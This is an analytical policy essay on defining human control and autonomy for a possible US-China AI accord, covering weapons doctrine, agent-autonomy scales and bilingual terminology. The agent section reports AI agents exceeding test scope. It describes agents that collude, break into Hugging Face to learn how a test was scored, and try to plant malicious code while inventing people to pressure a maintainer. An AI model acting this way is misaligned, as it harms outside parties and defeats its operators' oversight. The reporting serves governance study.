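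Soldiers and engineers usually describe human control of a military system in terms of a loop. With a human *in* the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With humans *out* of the loop, it attacks without approval and nobody can stop it. The terms are useful only if the speaker names the decision, since an officer can be in the loop for launching an operation but out of it for attacking each target.

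American practice is moving from a human "in" the loop towards a human "on" the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes how the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. In the doctrine, the Pentagon foresees a change from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and accepts that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", though "critical" is about as open to interpretation as "major". Monitoring is arguably a form of involvement, so the doctrine may be compatible with Bessent's sentence. The Pentagon also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term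 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Washington's definition

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current published version (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". A system counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it.

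A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A model of tank is too general to count. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot. The American distinction therefore depends much more on who selects the target than on who fires.

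The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", an official told Breaking Defense. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops receive them. Supervised systems that protect crewed ships or staffed bases from sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, provided they fire at equipment and not at people. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in urgent cases.

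*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon was still working on the revision late that month, and no new version seems to have come out by early December. An agreement that simply borrowed the American definition would therefore depend on a text that one party plans to review every year without consulting the other.

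### Beijing's definition

China gave the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons a list of five features in 2018, which the legal and security site Lawfare quotes:

- lethality
- autonomy, meaning that nobody intervenes in the task or controls it at any stage
- "impossibility for termination", so that nobody can stop the device once it has started
- indiscriminate effect, in that it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets"
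- evolution, in that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected

Lawfare calls this definition very narrow. If a weapon must have all five features to meet it, designers can avoid it by removing any one, for instance by adding an off switch. Armies also have little use for a weapon that kills regardless of the target. Probably no weapon in service today has all five features.

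Israel's Harpy, a drone that China bought in the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. The drone is autonomous under the American definition if nobody selected that radar beforehand, but not under the Chinese one, because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn.

In April 2018 Chinese diplomats told the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2018) that they supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them. Under so narrow a definition, such a ban would have restricted China very little. A more charitable explanation is that China wanted to start with weapons nobody could justify. It had supported a legally binding protocol as early as 2016.

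In a later working paper, China (2022) used much the same features to define only "unacceptable" systems. "Acceptable" ones may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and their use follows the laws of war. This is an improvement, because weapons that lack one of the five features must now meet some conditions. But some weapons fit neither category. If a drone can't be recalled but attacks only tanks and never learns, it lacks two of the features, so it isn't "unacceptable", and nobody can suspend it, so it isn't "acceptable" either.

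The 2022 paper introduces the five features with the words "include but not limited to". Those words widen the definition if the features are examples, but narrow it if they are requirements, because a weapon might then have to meet further conditions as well. The features are probably requirements, since if any one of them were enough, every rifle would be unacceptable because it is lethal.

Xi's wish that AI should "always" remain under human control sounds much like the condition for acceptable systems. If he meant it that way, the ability to suspend a system may be enough for him. Chinese officials could then accept Bessent's sentence thinking it means that a human can abort an attack, while Americans think it means that an officer approves the attack.

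### What the UN talks decided

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has been working on autonomous weapons there since 2017. The 18 December version of the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Adding "identify" probably changes little, because the American directive already defines selecting a target as identifying it for attack. China's conditions about termination and evolution don't appear in the December wording. But that wording was provisional, because no part of it was final until the delegates had agreed on everything.

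In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The organisers had not yet published it, so the December draft is only a guide to its contents. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which follows a Washington Post report, says that American and Russian delegates pressed for changes for about 15 hours on the last day. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, nearly double the number in many others. They succeeded in removing requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and a rule that a person must verify AI-identified targets before a strike.

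Washington had a rule removed that required a person to check the target. Eleven weeks later, Bessent announced that both presidents wanted humans involved in military decisions. Checking the target is about the plainest meaning "involved" could have, but Washington may see no contradiction. Its position in Geneva fits an understanding in which somebody orders each major operation but nobody has to check each target.

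The convention's Review Conference ended early on 21 November, two days after the Shenzhen meeting. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a new protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. This divides the weapons differently, by how they behave and what they attack.

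The United States and China could use the group's wording, which both delegations have spent years discussing. They would have to work out the rest themselves to have a rule before 2028.

### Two systems under every definition

The Phalanx gun has defended American warships against missiles since 1980, and Chinese warships carry similar weapons. In automatic mode, it detects incoming missiles by radar and fires without human approval. A missile that skims the sea at three times the speed of sound may reach the ship about half a minute after it comes over the horizon, so the ship could be sunk if the gun had to wait for a person to approve firing.

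A planning system works further from the fighting. It reads satellite images and intercepted messages and recommends buildings to bomb. An officer looks at each recommendation for a few seconds and approves it, then aircraft carry out the attacks.

| Definition | Air-defence gun in automatic mode | Planning system with approval in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Autonomous, but allowed and normally exempt from senior review | Not autonomous, because an officer selects the target. Perhaps not a weapon system at all |
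| China's five features | Not covered: the crew can switch it off, and it doesn't learn | Not covered: an officer intervenes |
| China's "acceptable" category | Acceptable, if its use follows the laws of war | Acceptable on the same condition, if it counts as a weapon |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Autonomous, if "lethal" covers a gun aimed at missiles | Not autonomous, because an officer intervenes |
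| CSIS's proposal | Autonomous | Autonomous only if it can also run without the approval |
| Bessent's sentence | Probably not a "major" action | Allowed, because a human is "involved" |

None of these definitions covers the planning system, although it may choose hundreds of places with people inside. Those based on target selection do cover the gun, which mostly shoots at missiles and has been in service for 46 years. Neither navy would accept a ban based on target selection unless it made an exception for missile defence. A ban based on China's five features would permit both systems and almost every other weapon.

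CSIS wants the American directive to cover software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. It argues that such software selects and engages targets in the directive's sense, and will soon do so without an operator. CSIS also urges the United States to build this software faster, which makes its point about the definition more persuasive, because people who want more autonomy have no obvious reason to exaggerate how much the word covers. Still, under its proposal, a planning system that can't act without approval would fall outside the definition, even if the approval is hurried. Lawyers have to decide what counts as approval, because redefining "weapon" won't solve this problem.

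### Approval and judgment

American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to the Ukrainian site Glavcom's summary of the Washington Post report. Working around the clock, one officer would have had about 86 seconds to check each target, and ten officers sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes. The summary doesn't give the number of officers or the time they took, so the number of targets can't show whether anybody exercised judgment. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender marked as a target. Israel's military replied that its analysts check targets independently.

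People also tend to trust a machine when they have little time. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery near the Iraqi border mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the computer's classification and fired, killing both airmen. A human in the loop made the final decision, but almost everything the crew knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to be checking.

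Campaigners want "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The American government prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in its directive on autonomous weapons. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to use a weapon that then finds its own targets, whereas "control" suggests that somebody is steering it. Critics dislike "appropriate" because the military decides what is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns about these weapons.

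The argument for the American position is better than its critics usually allow. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, American officials described an operator who controls every function of a weapon but approves its recommendations by reflex, and so exercises little or no judgment over the use of force. Likewise, the officer with the planning system controls every strike but judges hardly any of them. The crew of the air-defence gun, by contrast, doesn't control each shot but may have thought carefully about when to switch to automatic mode.

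Delegates in Geneva tried to combine the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but were still debating what that meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group that follows the talks. This standard is rather open. Two governments could make it more definite by listing what the person must have: enough time, evidence that doesn't come from the system's own recommendation, some idea of who else is near the target, and the authority to refuse without being punished.

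### A clause for Shenzhen

If Washington and Beijing wanted to put their understanding in writing, they could drop the word "major" and separate planned attacks from last-second defence:

> Neither party's armed forces, coast guard or intelligence services shall begin an attack on another state's territory, forces or computer networks unless a named commander has ordered it and set its purpose, area and duration. A person must select each target, or each specific group of targets, before the attack reaches it. That person must have examined evidence other than an AI system's recommendation and had the time and authority to refuse. These duties apply whether the software is in a weapon or a planning system. A system may fire without approval for each shot only at incoming missiles, shells and uncrewed aircraft, and only while an operator can stop it.

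The clause combines the American idea of a specific target group with the Chinese idea that people must be able to suspend a system. Under it, the Phalanx gun could keep defending a ship against missiles. If a crewed aircraft approached, a person would have to decide whether to fire, as the Patriot crew did in 2003, but based on their own evidence. Navies would object that a crewed jet may give nearly as little warning as a missile.

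Both militaries would lose capabilities they want. Under the clause, a Harpy could attack only radars that someone had picked out in advance. The clause would also restrict weapons that have to work without radio contact, such as uncrewed submarines and cheap drones whose signals the enemy is jamming. The United States fought in September to remove a weaker requirement, so it is very unlikely to sign this one now. The two governments might begin with planned strikes on land, where there is usually time to think.

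Speed is a poor reason to skip human judgment on those strikes. Spending ten minutes on each of a thousand targets would take 167 hours, or 21 officers working one eight-hour shift each. A military that can fly a thousand strikes in a day can find that many officers, though they would need training and access to the underlying intelligence.

The weakest point is the requirement that somebody really judged the target. A log can record that an officer had a file open for ten minutes, but not whether the officer thought about it, and someone who trusts the software may approve everything after ten minutes as readily as after ten seconds. An outsider would learn more from a record of refusals, but that record would also reveal how each military chooses its targets, so neither government is likely to show it to the other.

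## When is a software agent acting autonomously?

Most military definitions of autonomy depend on who selects the target. An AI agent that answers a company's email or repairs its software has no target. The agent takes hundreds of small steps, and the person who set the task may look only at the result. If two governments borrowed the military wording and called an agent autonomous whenever it acts without further human intervention, the definition would cover nearly every agent sold, because customers buy agents to avoid taking those steps themselves.

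People who worry about autonomous agents usually mean something narrower, but between them they use "autonomous" for at least four different properties. In the examples below, a firm has told an agent to cut the firm's bill for rented computers.

| Property | Example | What an investigator would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Running for a long time without supervision | The agent switches off idle machines every night for a year, on a fixed schedule, and nobody looks | How long it ran and whether anyone was watching |
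| Choosing the means | The agent works out that moving old files to cheaper storage would save most, and asks before moving them | How much of the plan came from a person |
| Choosing or changing the goal | The agent starts improving the firm's security instead, because it rates that as more important | What it was trying to achieve, before and after |
| Acting outside what anyone authorised | The agent uses a colleague's password to cancel another department's machines | Where the limits were and whether it crossed them |

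A rule that limits how long agents may run alone would catch the nightly schedule, which runs alone the longest of these but would worry nobody. It would miss the use of the colleague's password, which takes a few seconds and could do real damage. Changes of goal are the hardest to establish, because a log records what an agent did and investigators have to infer what it was trying to do.

### Automation or autonomy?

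*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) has the strictest definition. A system is autonomous only if it "is capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. Software that merely works without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated", and a system that operates under outside control or oversight is "heteronomous". The standard defines an AI agent as an automated entity, so an agent could work alone for a month and choose all its own methods without being autonomous in this sense.

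Two words in that definition would cause problems in an agreement. "Capable" makes autonomy an ability, so an agent that has never changed its goal might still qualify, and somebody would have to test for that ability. "Oversight" seems to mean that an autonomous system can become heteronomous when someone supervises it attentively, even if the system itself hasn't changed. Under the Pentagon's directive, by contrast, a weapon stays autonomous while an operator watches it.

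The European Union's AI Act sets a far lower bar for autonomy. It defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), quoting the Act, explain this as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". *How to define an AI System under the AI Act*, a paper from CEDPO, a confederation of European data protection organisations, counts ChatGPT as independent enough because nobody specifies its answers precisely, even though a person has to type in each request.

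ISO/IEC 22989 describes AI systems in almost the same words as the European definition, but says they operate with "varying levels of *automation*" rather than autonomy. If the United States and China agreed that no AI system may act autonomously on the internet, the ban would cover very little under the ISO/IEC definition, but under the European one it would cover even a chatbot that looks up the weather.

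The ISO/IEC text has one diplomatic advantage. The American and Chinese standards bodies both belong to ISO, so neither government would be adopting the other's definition. But ISO doesn't use "autonomy" consistently. In its vocabulary for ships, ISO (2022) describes autonomy as operation without human assistance, under certain conditions, by processes that people have "designed and verified" for it. A runaway agent could not be autonomous in that sense, because nobody would have verified its processes for operating outside human control. The British standards body's aviation vocabulary, BSI (2024), treats autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control.

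*Autonomous systems*, a glossary from the German research institute bidt, shows another problem, which is making safety part of the definition of autonomy. EU rules call mobile machinery autonomous if it has a mode that ensures all essential safety functions without an operator's constant attention. If one of those functions fails, the machine no longer counts as autonomous, though it would be more natural to say it is no longer safe. If negotiators similarly made good behaviour part of their definition, it would exclude the agents they were worried about.

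### What the people were doing

Other texts define autonomy by how much people are involved. The catastrophic risks in California's SB 53 include a cyberattack by a frontier model "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if it could cause death or damage on the scale the law requires for weapons. The clause also covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* shortens the quoted phrase to "autonomous", which is probably how most readers understand it.

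One advantage of this drafting is that oversight matters only in combination with a listed harm, so nobody has to decide whether an email assistant is autonomous. But the law doesn't define "meaningful", and any one of the three kinds of involvement seems to be enough to exclude an attack from the clause. A developer relying on this exception would have to argue that its staff were supervising the attack, which would be awkward to do in court. SB 53 also lists "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a separate risk, regardless of the amount of supervision.

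*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a scale. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after what the user does. Most of the examples below follow the paper's, in which a user wants a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. The descriptions of the top two levels come from *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the scale for agents that firms build for themselves.

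| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and searches, and the agent suggests queries or summarises a page on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences. The user can comment or pause it, but may not be able to take over |
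| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for permission, in risky situations specified beforehand |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything and the user can only monitor |

On this view, an agent's autonomy is a choice its developers make, separate from its capability and from what Feng and colleagues call agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could do sums all day without supervision, so it has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents, but asks for feedback at every turn, has more agency and less autonomy. A limit on autonomy alone would restrict the first agent but not the second.

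Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to issue "autonomy certificates" stating the level at which an agent operates. That could suit an agreement between governments, and the *TrustX* framework notes that a similar scale for self-driving cars has already served as a basis for regulation. But the meaning of a level depends on the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, also sets out an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the levels after the role of the AI. Level 3 on that scale is an equal collaboration between human and AI, while on the scale of Feng and colleagues it means that the agent leads and the human gives advice. Two governments could therefore both promise to stay at or below level 3 and disagree about whether the agent may lead.

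### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test of their hacking skills. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). (METR is an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models.)

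OpenAI staff started the test by launching tens of thousands of agents, which they gave hacking exercises and meant to keep apart. Each agent's instructions specified which weakness in its target to use and warned that any other method would fail. The test designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, though nobody intended this. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and shared out the work. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test was scored. No person had ordered the attack, and METR found that the agents recognised it was outside their task and took part anyway.

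| Wording | Was the attack autonomous? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Arguably | The agents left the domain they were meant for, a closed test, but most of them still seem to have been trying to pass it |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The agents had some independence, as any chatbot does |
| SB 53's oversight phrase | Probably | Nobody directed the attack, but people had launched the agents, and "meaningful" has no definition |
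| Feng and colleagues, if only humans count as users | Yes, at level 5 | No person had a part in the agents' work beyond watching |
| Feng and colleagues, if AI systems count too | Less so, for many of the agents | Other agents gave them work and replied to their questions |

The agents may or may not count as autonomous under the ISO/IEC definition, depending on whether their goal changed. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. This could be described as a new goal or as the old goal pursued as a group. The researchers had access to the agents' written reasoning but could only interpret it.

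The European wording and level 5 of the scale by Feng and colleagues both cover the attack, but they also cover everything else that happened in the test. Agents that only worked on their exercises had the same design, and presumably the same level, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 comes closer to singling out the attack, although the attack almost certainly did too little damage to meet the law's threshold. Its phrase about evading the developer's control describes the events better than its phrase about oversight.

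The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI". Under this definition, which is reasonable for engineers who connect agents to one another, a group of agents that keep asking each other for permission could score low on autonomy with no human in the group. At OpenAI, a few agents became coordinators and handed out hundreds of tasks. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinator. They may have taken such requests for genuine instructions, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases.

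An agreement has to specify that only approval by a human counts, because approval by other agents can be mistaken for it. METR ran into this confusion when it used AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. One of the reviewing agents suggested that a deceptive act might be less worrying than it looked because the agent that committed it had obtained approval from the other agents.

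### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

Establishing that the attack was unauthorised took far less interpretation. Hugging Face was outside the limit set for the exercise, and nobody there had agreed to take part. An investigator could conclude this without deciding what goals the agents had or how closely anyone was supervising them.

*Incident Report* (2026), published in August by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), supports the same point. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, which implies that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software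 project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI describes the actions as "autonomous, unsanctioned". It could count the unsanctioned ones by comparing what each agent did with the scope of the exercise. The institute says it can't yet be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world, but this doesn't affect the count. The unit of counting does affect it, because most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. A treaty that limited "incidents" would therefore have to say whether the 19 actions count as nineteen incidents, ten or roughly one.

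A good objection to relying on authorisation is that it depends on how well somebody wrote the instructions. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish as worded. AISI had deliberately given its agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' safety filters for hacking, but it had not told them to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the rules. Arguably, the agents carried out their instructions using the access AISI had given them.

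AISI can partly answer this objection, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. It also says that such instructions hadn't previously seemed necessary for models with safety training. The objection still matters for an agreement, because if "unauthorised" means only what an operator has forbidden in writing, an operator can report fewer unauthorised actions by forbidding less.

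The permission of whoever owns the affected system also counts, and it does not depend on how the task was worded. GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, and that would be true whatever AISI had put in its prompt. Similarly, OpenAI could not have authorised a break-in at Hugging Face by wording its exercise differently.

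### Setting the limits beforehand

A clause could accept a broad meaning of "autonomous", since ordinary agents will fall under it anyway, and restrict what they may do in that condition:

An AI agent acts autonomously when it takes an action that no human has specifically approved. It may do so only within limits its operator recorded before starting it: its task, the computer systems and accounts it may use and for what purpose, and how long it may run. The record cannot permit an agent to enter a private computer system without the owner's consent or to pose as a human. Another AI system cannot widen the limits or give consent. The operator must be able to stop the agent at any time, and must stop it on learning that it has crossed a limit.

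The agent that switches off idle machines for a year would comply. The attack on Hugging Face would breach the clause because the company was not on any list and had not consented. The agents' requests to one another would be no defence. AISI's record might have listed only "the internet", which would have made the list useless, but inventing people would still have been a breach.

This wording would still allow an agent to change its goal, provided it nominally kept to its task and stayed within the listed systems. People who fear losing control of AI may think this leaves out the main danger, and they may be right. But until somebody can reliably tell what an agent's goal is, neither government could show that it had kept to a ban on goal changes.

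Espionage is a more awkward gap because American and Chinese agencies both break into foreign networks, and neither government would give up using AI agents to do it. Both would insist on an exception for operations that a government has ordered. But the victim of an intrusion would then not know whether a government had ordered it or an agent had acted on its own, and a government caught spying would have a strong reason to blame the agent.

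The clause is most likely to fail because the operator writes the record. A company in a hurry will list every system it can think of and describe the task in one vague line. Technical barriers are better than lists on paper, and AISI is now building finer controls on what its agents can reach, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Even when the list is short, an agent can use a permitted system for another purpose. The agents at OpenAI sent their messages through a service they were allowed to use for installing software. The clause therefore asks for each system's purpose as well as its name, though somebody still has to judge whether a particular use fitted that purpose.

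The suspected party also keeps the record, and could write it the day after an attack. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July without knowing what anyone had told them to do, but METR needed OpenAI's own transcripts to learn that nobody had ordered the attack.

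## Do the English and Chinese terms mean the same thing?

Two governments that agreed on an English clause about AI agents would still have to write it in Chinese, which has no single equivalent for several of the key words. The best evidence of the differences comes from two glossaries published in August 2024, one by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the other by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. The two institutions have run a track-two dialogue on AI in national security since October 2019, and each team wrote its own definitions of much the same terms. Tsinghua published its glossary in both languages, so readers can compare the Chinese wording with the centre's own English translation.

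### "Super intelligence"

The two governments' names for the dialogue they announced in September 2026 differ in scope. The White House said that both leaders would use "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese text kept 人工智能 (réngōng zhìnéng), the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. Beijing said it respected the American wording, but that didn't commit China to using it.

In technical English, superintelligence (SI) usually means AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. If "SI incidents" meant that, there might be nothing to report yet through the new communication channel. Trump's officials seem to mean advanced AI in general. The Chinese wording, "AI incidents", would also cover a drone that crashed because of ten-year-old vision software. These differences matter little while the two sides are only exchanging views, but they would matter as soon as one side complained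 that the other had failed to report something.

Beijing may also have had substantive reasons. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, who takes part in the dialogue, wrote in June 2026 that China's strategy documents do not explicitly adopt the concept of artificial general intelligence, AI that can learn and reason across many fields. Superintelligence refers to AI more capable than that. According to Lu, American policy focuses on making the strongest models stronger, while China tries to spread AI through its economy.

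Tsinghua's list also already used the abbreviation SI for "swarm intelligence", the ability of many simple machines to do a complicated job together.

### Why there are two lists

Several participants explained their reasons at an event in January 2025, recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American team, said that without shared definitions the two teams had struggled to understand each other precisely. Dong Ting of CISS recalled that everybody agreed AI's risks should be managed but kept coming back to what those risks were. She added that the teams could still discuss terminology when relations were too poor for much else.

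Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, described an earlier exercise in which each team wrote memos about how AI can fail. The memos made it harder to believe that the other country was ignoring such failures, a belief that gives a country a reason to cut corners on safety to keep up.

Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) reports that the Chinese team proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and that 25 had achieved "joint interpretation". In Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six:

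- weapons systems
- unmanned systems
- autonomy and automation
- autonomous weapons systems
- lethality
- human-machine interaction

The two teams decided not to write common definitions. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they did not want to settle for lowest-common-denominator definitions and preferred to compare what each government's agencies had already published. "Joint interpretation" therefore probably means that the teams explained a term to each other, whether or not they agreed about it.

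The American list, which Brookings (2024) has updated twice, draws mainly on Pentagon documents. The Chinese team used national technical standards, military reference books and government position papers. Neither list is government policy, and the American experts say that none of their definitions is official.

Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the dialogue, credited the glossary with the Lima understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. That is doubtful, because the glossary came out less than three months before Lima, and by Sullivan's account the governments had been negotiating the understanding for over a year. The dialogue itself may have helped, because its members had agreed on the same principle by the spring of 2024.

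### 自主 and 自动

The usual Chinese word for "autonomous" is 自主 (zìzhǔ), which joins "self" and "master". "Automatic" is 自动 (zìdòng), which joins "self" and "move".

| | American team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (in the Chinese list, 自主控制, autonomous control) | Accomplishing goals "independently, or with minimal supervision" in complex and unpredictable environments | Sensing, deciding, coordinating and acting without human intervention in an unstructured environment, to reach a goal set in advance |
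| Automation (自动控制, automatic control) | Performing narrower or more constrained tasks with little or no supervision | Running according to a pattern set in advance, without direct human participation |

The Americans call autonomy and automation very similar and treat the difference as one of degree. Their example is an autonomous aircraft with subsystems that automate navigation and balance. The Chinese team distinguishes more sharply between a machine that makes its own decisions and one that follows a set pattern.

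An air-defence gun that fires by fixed rules at whatever its radar detects is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which the American team adopts for weapons, but a Chinese officer could reasonably call it 自动 (automatic). If the US asked China to declare its autonomous guns, China could honestly reply that it had only automatic ones.

The English and Chinese terms also differ, though less, in how much supervision they allow. A drone whose operator corrects it once an hour can be autonomous in the American sense, which allows "minimal supervision", but perhaps not in the Chinese sense.

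The English translation of Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) obscures the distinction Tsinghua's experts drew between automation and autonomy. It describes automatic control as "an autonomous operation of machines", where the Chinese original has 自动地, "automatically". An American who read only the English would conclude that the Chinese treat automation as a kind of autonomy.

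自主 also has a political meaning. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that China should build AI hardware and software that are 自主可控 (zìzhǔ kěkòng), "independent and controllable", meaning independent of foreign suppliers. Context makes this clear to a Chinese reader, but a word-for-word translation could make it seem that Xi was calling for autonomous AI.

The phrase "meaningful human control" also changes in translation. The Chinese heading is 有目的的人类控制, which is closer to "purposeful human control". The Chinese team asks for a person's final confirmation at critical points, such as checking the target, locking on to it and carrying out the strike. The American team asks for informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators, but doesn't specify when the decision must come. A commander who switches on a well-tested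 weapon and lets it find its targets might satisfy the American definition, but the Chinese one would require someone to confirm before the weapon struck. On paper, the Chinese experts are stricter, though they note that the phrase comes from academic papers and is not an official military term.

### 迭代 and other words for getting better

迭代 (diédài) is the standard translation of "iteration" in mathematics and software. Neither Tsinghua's 2024 list nor its December 2025 list contains it. The English word appears in the dialogue's documents in two different senses. The American team uses "iterative" for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Tsinghua's interim report names "rapid iterations and self-learning capabilities" as a reason AI could become unpredictable and exceed human understanding. A ban on "self-iteration" might therefore cover either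 an everyday step in training or the runaway process that people fear.

The word "improve" is no safer. The American team defines machine learning as algorithms that "improve automatically through experience". The Chinese team describes computers that reorganise what they know to "continuously improve their own performance" (不断改善自身的性能). Under either list, a treaty stating only that no AI system may improve itself could be read, absurdly, as a ban on machine learning.

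Chinese experts have a stronger word, 进化 (jìnhuà, "evolve"), which comes from biology. China's definition of unacceptable weapons includes 进化性, the quality of evolving. The full Chinese wording describes a weapon that expands its functions and evolves its abilities, beyond what people predict. Tsinghua's English version includes the expanding functions but omits the evolving abilities, which are the part closest to self-improvement.

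A literal translation of "self-improvement" is 自我改进 (zìwǒ gǎijìn), and 自我进化 (zìwǒ jìnhuà) is "self-evolution", but neither phrase appears in those two lists. For the extreme case, negotiators would do better to start from TC260's phrase 自我递归提升 (zìwǒ dìguī tíshēng), "recursive self-improvement", though they would still have to define it.

### Four ways to help

Chinese offers a drafter several words for help, and they differ in what they imply about the helper.

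| Word | Documented use | English in the same or a parallel text |
|---|---|---|
| 协助 (xiézhù) | Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention; also the work of robots, in Tsinghua's 2024 list | "assist" |
| 帮助 (bāngzhù) | Expert exchanges that reduce misjudgement, in Tsinghua's June 2026 report | "help" |
| 辅助 (fǔzhù) | AI in conflict mediation, in the same report | "help support" |
| 赋能 (fùnéng) | AI giving new abilities to terrorist organisations, in the same report | "enable" |

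协助 is the natural choice for a prohibition because diplomats already use it in one. 辅助 suggests a supporting role, as in software that helps a commander make decisions. If a translator used 辅助 in a clause on weapons, somebody might argue that the ban didn't cover a model that did most of the design, because the model was doing more than supporting someone.

赋能 literally means "to give ability". *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) translates it as "enable". The word describes the effect on the recipient, as the IDAIS scientists did when they wrote of increasing the "ability" of actors. But Chinese writers also use it for welcome effects. In the same collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University uses 赋能 for the benefits that AI brings to armed forces, which he weighs against the risks of AI. The word is probably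 too broad for a prohibition, although it would suit the part of a clause that measures uplift.

### 安全 and 可控

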